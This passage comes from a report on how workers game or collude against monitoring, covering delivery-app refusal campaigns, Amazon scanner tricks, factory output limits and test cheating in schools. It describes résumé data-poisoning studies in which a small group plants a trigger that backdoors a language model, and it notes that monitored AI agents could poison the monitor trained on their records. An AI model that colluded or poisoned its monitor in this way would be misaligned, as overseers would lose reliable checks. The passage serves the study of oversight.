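Drivers can also withhold their work one order at a time. In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to someone else for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They therefore urged drivers to refuse every order that paid less than $7. By April 2021 the campaign had attracted about 40,000 gig workers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by McCarty Carino (2021) in *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?*

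Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner spent time in the campaign's Facebook groups and modeled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024). They also searched forums, newspapers and earlier research for similar efforts and found 30. They classified eight as information sharing, such as forums where people who do small online tasks rate the clients who post them. They classified another 21 as joint strategies, including Uber log-offs and the phones in trees, and one, by truck drivers dealing with electronic logging devices, as both.

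The list shows how varied such tactics are, but it provides little evidence of how often they work. Sigg and colleagues looked for cases of collective action, so they could not count failed attempts. Not all the participants are workers. The list includes a band that asked its fans to stream silent tracks on Spotify, and a so far theoretical scheme for confusing facial recognition. Some cases involve the people who do the checking. For instance, freelancers on the platform Upwork ask clients for particular ratings, which would be a side deal if the client agreed.

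In the model of #DeclineNow, the app offers each order to a randomly chosen idle driver. If that driver refuses, the pay rises by d dollars and the app chooses again. Drivers in the campaign refuse until the pay reaches their threshold, and all other drivers accept any offer. Let q be the share of idle drivers who refuse, and Z the number of refusals needed to reach the threshold.

The first rise happens if the first driver refuses, which has probability q. The second happens only if the next driver refuses as well, which has probability q², and so on. The expected rise in pay is therefore

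d(q + q² + ... + q^Z).

If an order starts at $3 and each refusal adds 25 cents, it takes 16 refusals to reach $7. The table also shows how often such an order ends up with a driver in the campaign, which happens only if the next driver drawn after those 16 refusals is also a member.

| Share of idle drivers who refuse | Expected rise in pay | Chance that a refuser gets the order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.25 | less than 0.001% |
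| 90% | $1.83 | 17% |
| 99% | $3.68 | 84% |
| 100% | $4.00 | 100% |

If half the idle drivers join a refusal campaign, average pay on orders that start at $3 rises by 25 cents, and the members get almost none of those orders. Even when nine in ten refuse, average pay rises by less than half of the possible $4, and the remaining tenth of drivers take 83 per cent of the orders. Recruiting the last few holdouts matters more than recruiting the first few thousand drivers, because an order's pay stops rising as soon as one driver accepts it.

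### Who gains from refusing

Sigg and colleagues proved that in their model the average driver always earns more with the campaign than without it, however few take part. When a driver refuses an order, the app keeps raising the pay until somebody accepts, so drivers as a group deliver the same number of meals as before, at the old pay or better.

How they share the gain depends on the number of drivers for the available work. Sigg and colleagues simulated one order a minute and half an hour per delivery, so 30 drivers can keep up. They set the starting pay at $4 and the driver's costs at $3.60 per order. With 30 drivers or fewer, each is always busy, delivers two orders an hour and clears 80 cents an hour. A driver who refuses anything below $7 clears $6.80 an hour.

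During such a shortage, a driver doesn't need the campaign to get higher pay. No one else is idle, so an order the driver refuses comes back with another 25 cents added. Refusing is then individual gaming, in the terms used here. But DoorDash probably wouldn't offer one person the same meal a dozen times while the customer waited.

When drivers are plentiful, a refused order goes to another driver, who gets the higher pay. Refusing then works only if drivers act together, and free riding becomes attractive. If there are 60 drivers for work that 30 can do, 30 drivers outside the campaign could deliver everything, so members can count on getting some orders only if more than half of all drivers have joined. With 150 drivers for the same work, more than four-fifths must join. Below these thresholds, members may still get orders by luck, but in the simulations they soon earn less than drivers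 who accept everything. Free riders do best when the campaign is large and drivers only slightly outnumber the jobs.

An app probably offers each order only to drivers near the restaurant. Sigg and colleagues allowed for this by drawing ten idle drivers at random for each order, and found that taking part then became profitable with somewhat fewer members. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who has driven for Uber, similarly told McCarty Carino that the tactic can work particularly well in small areas with few drivers, such as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, where the campaigners worked. Whether nearly everyone in one town has joined matters more than a national membership of 40,000.

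Cameron doubted that the effect would last, since DoorDash could recruit more drivers or change the app so that it never offered more than $7. The model leaves out both responses. It also keeps the number of drivers fixed, although higher pay should attract more of them even if the company does nothing. Each newcomer who has not heard of the campaign gives its members less reason to continue.

Sigg and colleagues suggest that members could work in shifts. If 48 of 60 drivers belong to the campaign and only half of them work at a time, 36 drivers instead of 60 compete for work that 30 can do. The share of refusers among the active drivers drops from 80 to 67 per cent, but for large groups the smaller surplus outweighs this. However, while a driver can refuse an order without consulting anyone, shifts require a timetable and enough trust to stay at home when others are earning.

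Some campaigners tried to enforce participation by shaming drivers who took low-paying orders, as one would expect if drivers did not otherwise gain by taking part. But a DoorDash driver cannot see who accepted an order, while the men at the airport could see who drove away.

There is little direct evidence on pay. In a test that drivers organised through a Facebook group, those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before costs, and those who declined the low-paying ones earned $21.15. This does not show that refusals raised pay, because a driver who declines bad orders and waits for good ones may earn more even if the offers stay the same. The labour activist James Farrar gave a more direct example from the British company Deliveroo, whose offer for one delivery rose from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. This example supports the drivers' theory of how such apps work,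 but it concerns a single order.

### Supervisors that learn from data

As the drivers understood it, DoorDash's software follows a fixed rule of adding 25 cents and offering the order again. Other supervisory software learns its rules from data that include the conduct of the people it judges. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that a small group can have much more influence over software of this kind.

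Researchers used almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform to train a language model to tag résumés with information technology skills. Before training, a group of freelancers planted an unusual character in their résumés and changed the accompanying skill label, so that the model would learn to give that label to any résumé containing the character. This succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés, a fraction of one per cent of the total. If the group could not change the labels, it needed to alter a few hundred résumés.

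Such a small group can succeed because it does not have to outweigh all the other data. It competes only with other résumés that contain the same signal. For a model that learns perfectly from its data, Hardt and colleagues derived a guarantee that, in its most cautious form, puts the success rate at no less than

1 − u(1 − a)/a,

where a is the group's share of the data and u is how often the signal occurs in everybody else's. If the group makes up 0.5 per cent of the data and the signal occurs in one ordinary résumé in 10,000, the success rate is at least 98 per cent. If it occurs in one in 100, the formula guarantees nothing. Hardt and colleagues corrected the version for imperfect learners in 2024, which does not affect this example.

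In the experiments, a better-trained supervisor could be manipulated with fewer altered résumés, because a model that learns more from its data also learns more from the résumés the group altered. A single freelancer contributes too little data to change what the model learns. An overseer who retrains a monitor on records produced by the monitored AI agents would be in a similar position to the platform, and could not rely on an honest majority of agents to protect the monitor. However, the experiments used stored data, and the platform in them did not look for odd résumés before training.

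A small group has to be accurate, though. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions and, for example, planted the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases, enough such mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to just under 60.

*Sync or Sink* also compared a group that made up 0.25 per cent of the data, in which one member in ten made mistakes, with a group twice that size in which four in ten did. In some settings the smaller group did better, even though the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.30 per cent of the data against 0.225). The mistakes must therefore have actively harmed the larger group's results. According to the paper's theory, this happens when the faulty résumés resemble the correct ones but teach the model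 a different answer.

Rival groups can interfere with each other in the same way. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), two groups planted signals in the same set of résumés, each to promote a different job label. Groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone could see their success rate fall to about 25 per cent when both acted at once, though neither was trying to stop the other. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and relates their success to their sizes and how well their aims agree.

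## Fieldwork in warehouses and factories

Amazon pays its warehouse workers by the hour, so unlike the drivers at Reagan National, they can't raise their pay by going offline together for a few minutes, but they can protect their scores. To learn how, Cheon and Erickson studied three online communities run by warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. Cheon read them for a year, followed them for at least 20 hours a week during two shorter periods, and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 different warehouses in 12 American states.

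The researchers did not observe work inside a warehouse or interview any managers. Many of the people Cheon approached turned her down, often because they doubted that she was independent of Amazon. The researchers also expect that those who did talk kept some tricks to themselves. The study therefore explains well how the tricks work but can't show how many workers use them.

### Tricks at the scanner

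Workers call the time from one scan to the next "scan to scan". The software uses these intervals to calculate an hourly rate and also records gaps. A worker who scans nothing for about three to five minutes accumulates "time off task" and has to explain the gap to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

Nearly all the tricks are individual gaming. Most change the order or timing of scans and leave the rest of the job much as it was. A worker with ten copies of a book to put away is supposed to scan each copy, shelve it, and scan the shelf before moving to the next. One interviewee instead scanned a copy and the shelf ten times in a row and then shelved the whole pile, which lowered the recorded time per book. Another picked small goods such as chocolate bars first, to build up a good rate before getting to the popcorn machines.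 A picker can also stretch a break by getting two items ready for their final scan, then scanning one as the break begins and the other on coming back.

Some tricks cause problems for other people. A picker whose route is too spread out can log out for five minutes, until the software gives the route to someone else, and then log in again in the hope of a better one. The colleague who gets the old route also gets its slow rate. Another interviewee printed copies of the barcodes for shelves and goods and scanned them all from one spot. Scanning the barcode on the shelf itself helps confirm that the goods are there, which scanning a printed copy can't do. According to one interviewee, Amazon regards mismatches between its warehouse stock and its online shop as its biggest problem.

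### Cover from the next station

A worker who put goods on shelves told Cheon and Erickson about a trick that needed a partner. Before leaving, the worker asked a friend at a nearby station to come over in two or three minutes, pick up the scanner and shelve an item. This took the friend about 30 seconds and kept the gap between scans too short to count as time off task. The two did this for each other.

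This is the simplest form of mutual cover. The scanner credits each item to whoever logged in, even if someone else is holding the scanner. The software also tolerates a few minutes of inactivity, so the friend can leave their own station without a gap appearing there. Covering a ten-minute absence would take about three visits and a minute and a half of the friend's time. The partners need little trust in each other, because each sees at once whether the other has kept the bargain and can return or refuse the favour the same day.

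The software doesn't detect the arrangement, but a manager who walks past an empty station can. Another interviewee had friends whom Amazon fired immediately after someone caught them sitting in the break room while clocked in. The case also rests on one worker's account, so it shows only that the method is feasible.

### Why joint action was rare

Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of workers acting together against the tracking system. Workers shared tricks online but mostly used them alone. This finding deserves some weight, because the researchers studied online communities where workers talked freely about breaking rules, and gathered the 2,500 most-answered posts from each. However, workers planning something together would have had good reason not to discuss it in a forum that anyone could join. Amazon's workers do sometimes organise, and other researchers have studied their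 strikes.

Cheon and Erickson suggest two explanations: the system scores each worker separately, and Amazon closely watches and obstructs attempts to unionize. The rewards also differ from those in ride-hailing, where drivers who log off together can gain within minutes. If a row of pickers slows down together, their hourly pay stays the same and each gets a bad score.

High turnover probably makes collusion even harder, because someone who expects to leave within months has less reason to build trust with colleagues or accept a bad score for a future benefit. In *Draining Bodies without Care*, Miszczynski draws on 114 interviews with workers at two Amazon warehouses in Poland and argues that such companies often organise for permanent turnover, because few people can keep up the pace for long. Amazon directly employed only 37 per cent of the interviewees at one warehouse in 2018, and 64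 per cent at the other in 2023.

The drivers at the airport also spent hours waiting together. Warehouse workers share a building but have little chance to talk, because the pace is intense and most stations are far apart. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees rarely exchanged tips with colleagues in person. A shared workplace seems to help workers collude only if they have idle time there.

Workers can sometimes coordinate despite these obstacles. Cheon and Erickson cite a study by Craig Gent of food distribution work, where the rules and devices also left little room for conversation. A small group of workers developed what Gent calls "collective guile", a shared understanding of the situation that let them coordinate slow-downs.

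### Managers who edit the record

Software can detect a gap between scans but not whether the worker was idle or the conveyor belt had stopped, so someone has to ask. Amazon's managers can accept a worker's explanation and clear the time, or reject it and issue a warning. The system wrongly recorded one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees as being on break for an hour, and the interviewee credited a decent relationship with management for avoiding trouble. For jobs without a scanner, such as restocking stations or clearing away empty containers, a manual entry may be the only record.

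Managers are also scored, for example on throughput per hour, which is the number of items handled divided by the hours worked. If a team of 20 handles 36,000 items in a ten-hour shift, its throughput is 180 items per hour. A manager who removes 20 of the team's 200 hours from the calculation raises the figure to 200 without anyone working faster. One interviewee said that managers did "hide hours in the system" in this way to avoid looking bad.

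A manager who does this alone is gaming a score, with the advantage of keeping the records. It would become a side deal if the workers agreed to it, for instance in return for having their own gaps excused. None of the interviewees described such a deal, but they could only report what they had seen or heard of their managers' conduct.

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 middle managers in Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018 and 2019 and 12 between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found the managers through informal networks, so frustrated ones may be overrepresented. They tried to reduce this risk by seeking out contrary cases and checking what they heard against company documents and dashboards.

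Several managers described shielding workers from the numbers. One said managers could discredit a report by blaming a technical fault, which gave the worker "an opening, a way out". Another defended people against bad evaluations by citing Amazon's official Leadership Principles, which superiors could not easily object to. But a manager who had often sided with employees lost the support of the personnel department, and another said the approach was impossible to sustain because of all the extra explaining it required.

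Managers also worked around the company's forecasts, and some kept private spreadsheets. One said that predicted workloads could be off by 40 or 50 per cent, and that the team made up the difference with leave or overtime without telling senior managers. If the result departed from the plan, a good story could explain it. Another recalled that during weeks of summer rain in Germany, everyone in the warehouse knew orders would rise and they had to call in agency workers, but the forecasters in Seattle had not made the connection.

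*The Algorithm's Middlemen* treats these practices as a form of resistance that mostly helps the company. Orders go out on time, and the forecasts look more reliable than they are. The adjustments are therefore hard to call collusion, even when a whole team conceals them, but they deprive headquarters of information about its own mistakes. To headquarters in Seattle, a record that a manager has corrected honestly looks the same as one touched up to make every indicator "show green".

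The study adds that managers could start to challenge the system if they shared methods of gaming it or coordinated slow-downs across shifts. But the practices it documents were mostly quiet and individual, in a country where unions are weak and managers feared for their jobs.

### Output limits in older factories

Workers held back output together long before scanners existed. In the early 1930s, Elton Mayo's research team observed men wiring telephone equipment at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago. The men kept to an informal quota and enforced it through ridicule, sarcasm and "binging", a punch on the arm. Mayo believed they restricted output because they did not understand management's economic reasoning.

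Donald Roy came to doubt this after eleven months as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. He kept a diary and told neither managers nor workmates that he was studying them. His article on the shop appeared in 1952, and in French in 2000 as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*. The company paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. Roy recorded what he earned, or would have earned without the guarantee, over 1,351 hours of piecework.

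| Hourly piecework earnings | Share of hours |
|---|---|
| Under $0.85 | 50.4% |
| $0.85 to $1.14 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.24 | 6.1% |
| $1.25 to $1.34 | 36.7% |
| $1.35 or more | 0.1% |

Earnings bunched just above $1.25 an hour because the operators had made that their ceiling. In his own trials, Roy found 20 jobs on which he could have averaged about $2.01 an hour. By keeping to the ceiling, he wasted 286 of the 786.5 hours he spent on these jobs. He once did all his productive work in three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift.

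The hours in which operators produced less than 85 cents' worth of work have a different explanation. Operators were guaranteed 85 cents an hour, so if a job could yield only 95 cents with full effort, they gained just ten cents by trying. On such jobs they slowed down, produced perhaps 50 cents' worth an hour and took the guaranteed pay. They didn't need to agree on this, because the pay scheme gave every operator the same reason to do it. This was correlated behaviour, as this report uses the term, and it accounts for much of the output that the company lost.

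The ceiling, by contrast, depended on everyone respecting it. Jack Starkey, an experienced operator whom Roy was sent to watch, told him that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on a job, the Methods Department would arrive the next day, speed up the work and halve the price per piece. Starkey said two operators had competed on the same machine until they reached $1.65 an hour, and the company then halved the price. At that speed they would have made 82.5 cents an hour, less than the guarantee, and they had to stay on the job because nobody else wanted it.

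An operator who broke the ceiling therefore earned a little more for a short time, at the expense of everyone who later did the job. Roy's workmates watched for this. Joe Mucha, who ran the same machine on the day shift, knew that Roy had made $10.01 the day before and warned him not to go above $10.25. When Roy turned in $10.50, Starkey asked whether he was trying to wreck things for everyone and told him that $1.29 an hour was acceptable but $1.30 was not. Operators could tell who was overproducing from the same count that the company used to pay them. The drivers in the DoorDash campaign could not find out as much about one another.

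Economists call this fear the ratchet effect: workers hold back because they expect good results to bring higher targets. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) notes that workplace anecdotes about it are common but that researchers have trouble identifying it empirically. Roy's workmates constantly talked about price cuts, but he thought that only an experiment that removed the threat could show whether it caused the ceiling. He also quoted a former Bell Telephone engineer, John Mills, on Western Electric's reputation for never cutting the price of a job. According to Mills, if a job paid too well, engineers redesigned it and the company set new terms, so the men at its Hawthorne plant may have understood management's reasoning quite well.

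Other staff helped the operators. Willie, the stock clerk, warned Roy that the Methods Department planned to change the tooling as a pretext for cutting the price of his best job. Willie also controlled how far ahead an operator could work, because a new rule required a work order before material for the next job could leave the store. One April evening Roy had produced enough by seven o'clock, with four hours of his shift left. He saw no advantage in making the last 23 pieces of the lot and could not get material for the next job, so he sat idle. On the night shift, when few senior managers were around, Ed Sokolsky finished his work early and sometimes went home, leaving a colleague to clock out for him. Operators on the day shift had to stretch the same work over eight hours because managers were present, which made them look busier but did not raise output.

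Michael Burawoy observed Roy's quota game, which the operators called "making out", at the same company in 1974, when it had new owners. According to Cheon and Erickson, Burawoy became absorbed in the game himself and decided that neither pressure from above nor the extra money explained how hard he worked. This is compatible with Roy's account, since a game of reaching a quota gives people a reason to work hard until they reach it and then stop.

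### What scanners removed and what they left

Roy's operators could save finished parts and turn them in on a later day, because parts didn't enter the official count until the operators handed them over. At Amazon, a scanner records each item as the worker handles it. Workers can still shift a scan by seconds or minutes, but they can't save a morning's output for the next day. They also can't finish early and sit idle for four hours, because the software flags a gap of a few minutes.

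The main reason for workers to limit their output also seems to have gone. In Roy's shop, a few operators shared a price per piece that they could protect by holding back. Amazon's workers earn an hourly wage, and the ones Cheon and Erickson met were trying to raise their scores. If Amazon considers recorded rates when it sets its targets, the worker who scans one book ten times may be making the job harder for everyone else. In Roy's shop, Starkey would have objected. But a warehouse worker has no obvious way to see who is inflating a score, and a few people holding back in one building would hardly affect a standard that headquarters sets for many buildings.

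People still supply and interpret the records that monitoring software uses. A colleague could clock out for Sokolsky in 1944, and a friend can scan an item for a worker at an Amazon station today. Managers still decide which gaps in the record have a good excuse. Continuous measurement has made these favours smaller and more frequent, because one clocking-out covered several hours and one scan covers about three minutes.

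### A curtain in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that concealment can also protect better ways of working. He studied a Chinese factory that made mobile phones for well-known brands. Management had made nearly everything visible, with long, clear lines of sight across the floor, hats coloured by role, and whiteboards showing hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior people at the plant knew who they were.

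The students' workmates soon taught them an official version of the job, for when a manager, customer or auditor came into view, and another version that was often faster. For example, operators were supposed to put a protective cover and a barcode label on each circuit board and then scan it. They had found that they could scan the labels while they were still on the roll. One student thought this made applying them at least four times as fast. The workers earned a flat rate per shift and got no bonus for the shortcut. They hid it because explaining an improvement to management took time and could get them into trouble.

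The whole line helped hide the shortcuts. Staff who delivered materials warned of visitors in advance, junior supervisors acted as lookouts, and the coloured hats made managers easy to spot from a distance. Line leaders knew about the shortcuts but pretended not to when their superiors were present. Bernstein notes similar leniency in American factories. In one that Melville Dalton described in 1959, managers ordered to carry out surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time and route.

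The practices on these lines were structured much like collusion, with lookouts, performances for visitors and supervisors who looked away. They persisted even though 6 per cent of the operators left every month. Newcomers could learn the routine quickly because they worked beside people who already knew it. The operators also met their targets as a line, so a shortcut at one station helped the rest, whereas an Amazon picker's good score doesn't help other pickers.

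Bernstein then tested what would happen if the lines were watched less. He had planned to make them more visible, but when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator remarked that they would be much more productive with curtains all the way round, and Bernstein adopted the idea. He chose two of 16 lines at random and enclosed them in curtains for five months. Counting day and night shifts separately, this gave him four curtained line-shifts to compare with 28 others.

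Before the change, the chosen lines made an average of 216 defect-free data cards an hour, and afterwards they made 240. The other lines stayed at about 218. Bernstein puts the improvement at as much as 10 to 15 per cent. In his statistical models, the estimated increase is between about 15 and 25 cards an hour, or 7 to 12 per cent of the earlier output.

People sometimes work harder because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein tried to rule this out by also following the night shift, whose members believed the curtain had to do with the day shift. They improved too. This safeguard was probably strongest at the start, because the crews swapped shifts about once a month. The experiment also enclosed only two physical lines in one factory, though the gain lasted the full five months.

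Operators attributed the improvement about equally to fixing problems quickly, experimenting with new methods, and being interrupted less and spending less time hiding. The students counted 16 innovations that operators tried in the first week. Workers moved between stations to clear bottlenecks and taught themselves their neighbours' jobs. A junior supervisor had the computers' English error messages translated, so operators no longer had to wait for an engineer whenever red text appeared.

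Some of the hidden practices were less clearly good for the company. In the first study, one student counted 17 people at 13 stations meant to have one operator each. Before an important visit, a member of staff led the surplus workers to a rest area. The extra workers helped the line meet its target, but hiding them concealed how much labour the target required. Many operators wore only one protective glove or cut the fingertips off their gloves, which they said did no harm. The same lookouts protected the faster labelling, the extra workers and the cut gloves, so the effort put into hiding a practice did not show whether management should have stopped it.

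The curtain hid how the operators worked, but throughout the experiment the factory's computers counted every device and recorded its defects, and engineers could see when a line went down. The operators moved their whiteboards outside the curtain and kept writing up smooth hourly figures that matched the targets, while screens inside showed the real count. People at the factory learned of the higher output about a month later, from computer records in an analysts' monthly report, and then began stepping behind the curtain to see what had changed.

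## Manipulated metrics found in records

Records like the phone factory's can also expose manipulation that nobody witnessed, because false figures rarely show the same patterns as real ones. Some of the best evidence comes from American schools, where staff handle the answer sheets for tests on which their own jobs can depend.

### Answer sheets in Chicago

In the 1990s, Chicago elementary school pupils took a multiple-choice test every May. Schools received the test papers a week or two in advance. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks, which gave anyone who wanted to change answers an excuse to be erasing marks on the sheets. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for signs of cheating in the answers of about 20,000 pupils per grade per year between 1993 and 2000.

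One sign was a gain that vanished. Pupils who have learned more than usual keep some of the advantage the following year, but pupils whose answers someone has altered fall back. The researchers ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain that year, ranked the same pupils by their gain the next year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives only 1.06.

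The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. Someone in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so the researchers looked for blocks of identical answers. They also looked for answers that were unusually alike across the whole test, and for a few questions on which pupils agreed far more than on the rest. Another sign was pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The researchers estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, so ten bright pupils who all got the first five easy questions right did not arouse suspicion.

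Either sign can arise by chance, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. The two signs were only slightly related among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers. Vanishing gains rose sharply in frequency among the classes with the most suspicious answers, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year, or 3.4 to 5.6 per cent when they used different cut-offs.

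They consider this a minimum, because their method missed most moderate cheating when they simulated it. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught 4 per cent of cases. When they changed six for half the class, it caught just under 60 per cent. Scattering the changes over the test reduced these rates to 2 and 34 per cent. Scores vary so much from year to year that a modest boost doesn't stand out.

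Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils with low scores. Cheating rose in the weakest classes and hardly changed in the strong ones, even though the city did not carry out its threat to replace staff at any elementary school on probation during the period. Third-grade teachers, who could give the test to their own pupils, were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than teachers in higher grades, who swapped classes for the test and so needed a colleague's cooperation to help their own pupils during it.

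### A retest under supervision

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited the two economists to choose classrooms for a retest. The next year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to choose by recent gains and answer patterns. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that specially trained staff from the central office gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table gives the reading results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

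| Group | Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress within a month. If pupils had tried less hard because the test did not count, scores should also have fallen in the classes with large gains but ordinary answers. The contrast was weaker in maths, where these classes lost 3.3 points and the most suspicious classes lost 10.7. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms whose scores had fallen especially far.

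The researchers also used the retest to compare the warning signs. The best predictor of a fall in scores was a pattern of right answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. Identical blocks of answers look the most damning but predicted much less. The statistical method would not have selected any of the four classes that anonymous callers had reported, though their scores fell as well. Four classes are too few to prove much, but colleagues may notice cheating that leaves no clear pattern in the answers.

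Suspicious classrooms tended to be in the same schools. When the share of cheating classes elsewhere in a school was ten percentage points higher, a class was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to cheat on the same test. The average likelihood was 1.1 per cent. Jacob and Levitt suggest that an administrator may have altered the answer sheets of several classes, teachers may have colluded, or the school's culture may have encouraged cheating. The threat of probation may also have given every teacher in a weak school the same reason to cheat alone, in which case their behaviour would be correlated without collusion. The airport price records also left it unclear whether drivers had agreed to log off.

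More retests within each school might have helped separate these explanations, but officials avoided them because principals objected. At least two schools showed systematic evidence of cheating by administrators. Teachers appeared to be responsible for most of the other cases.

### How Atlanta's schools organised cheating

Investigators in Atlanta could question people as well as study answer sheets. The governor of Georgia authorised the inquiry in 2010 after *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* found improbable rises in scores, according to Downey (2015), in *State*. The state had also asked the testing company to count erasures on the 2009 test. The company's scanners counted changes from wrong answers to right ones, and the company flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. It flagged more than a fifth of the classes in 52 of Atlanta's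 90 elementary and middle schools, but in only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (Governor's Special Investigators, 2011) acknowledges that erasures alone don't prove cheating. One maths coach, for example, said he had taught pupils to mark "b" or "c" when time was short and correct the answer later. The investigators therefore conducted more than 2,100 interviews. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They identified 178 educators as involved, including 38 principals, and 82 people confessed.

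Superintendent Beverly Hall set annual targets for every school and told principals she would replace them if they missed their targets for three years. She replaced 90 per cent of the principals during her tenure. Principals passed the threat on to teachers, and one made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because of low scores. Employees at schools that met 70 per cent of their targets each received a bonus of $50 to $2,000, but the investigators concluded that fear mattered much more than the money.

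Cheating also made the targets harder to meet, because the district based them on the previous year's results. Suppose a school reported that 60 per cent of pupils had met a standard when only 50 per cent had. If the next target was 63 per cent and the pupils did no better, the school had to inflate its result by 13 percentage points instead of ten. The machine operators Donald Roy studied had held back their output to prevent this kind of ratchet, but Atlanta's teachers could not do the same because low scores brought immediate punishment.

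At Parks Middle School, the investigators found that the principal had recruited a teacher in 2006 to open the sealed tests, copy them and later change answers. More teachers joined each year. The school's testing coordinator would not tolerate cheating, so the principal arranged for him to be elsewhere, once by taking him to a retirement lunch. Before the group altered the tests, the teacher recruited in 2006 photographed the coordinator's office so that they could put everything back in place. The coordinator's honesty gave little protection while the principal controlled the building and the timetable.

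In one year, the share of the school's eighth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent. Hall, the superintendent, held the principal up as a model and, in the AJC's account, rewarded and protected him. The principal was responsible for the integrity of the test, yet he recruited the workers, and Hall had her own reasons to welcome high scores. This differs from the usual idea of a side deal, in which a worker wins over a checker.

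Warnings about cheating were lost as they moved up the school hierarchy. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), from the Georgia governor's office, dates the first clear warnings to the winter of 2005–06. In 2009 a test monitor reported that teachers were pointing out answers. According to the investigators, an area director gave him blank forms and told him to fill them in again without that observation, because the public could request the forms.

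When the state sent observers to some schools in 2010, suspicious erasures fell sharply. At Parks, the share of flagged classes dropped from 89.5 to 4 per cent. Principals suggested that press coverage had made pupils afraid to erase, but that would not explain why the share rose from 3.9 to 19.4 per cent at a school with a new principal and no observers. At his previous school, which now had observers, the share fell from 40.7 to 5 per cent. His departure and the observers' arrival could each explain that fall, and this is only one case.

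Even this inquiry could not always trace a suspicious pattern to the people responsible. At Adamsville Elementary, the share of flagged classes fell from 27.8 to 1.9 per cent, which suggests impropriety in 2009. The investigators interviewed 11 people there but did not identify anyone responsible.

### Truck drivers' logs

Monitoring can stop the conduct it measures without reducing the harm. American law has limited truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. In early 2020, truckers could drive for up to 11 hours within a working day of up to 14, and then had to take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020).

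Truck drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks. In *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of Karen Levy's 2022 book on surveillance in trucking, Levinson writes that truckers, employers and customers all circumvented the limits on those hours when there was money to be made. Such cooperation is hard to uncover because the people best placed to contradict a false log also profit from it. The employer knows when the truck left, and the customer knows when it arrived.

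From December 2017, the government required nearly all long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device connected to the engine, so drivers could no longer alter the record with a pen. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller's *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021) analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. It compared small carriers, many of which had waited for the deadline to install monitoring devices, with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* summarises the results. Among carriers with a single truck, violations of the hours limits fell by 43 per cent, while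 violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

The researchers call this "offense displacement". A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours averaged 50 miles an hour. Within the 11-hour limit, the driver has to average almost 55 or give up part of the trip and the pay for it. The devices recorded hours but did not check for dangerous driving.

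Other research supports the main results. *Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers*, which used exempt drivers as its comparison group, also found that the mandate curbed major hours violations. Elking (2022) found that the mandate did not reduce traffic deaths. The evidence that it caused additional crashes is weaker. Comparing small carriers with large ones helps account for changes that affected the whole industry, but a surge in business that put more pressure on small carriers than on large ones could have produced the same figures.

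The drivers did not need to collude to react in this way. In a one-truck firm, the driver is often also the employer, and thousands of these drivers faced the same limit and the same bills. In FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*, Levy argued that if fatigue causes accidents, policy should address the causes of fatigue, and that the devices may be only a "Band-Aid".

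### Raters judged by agreement

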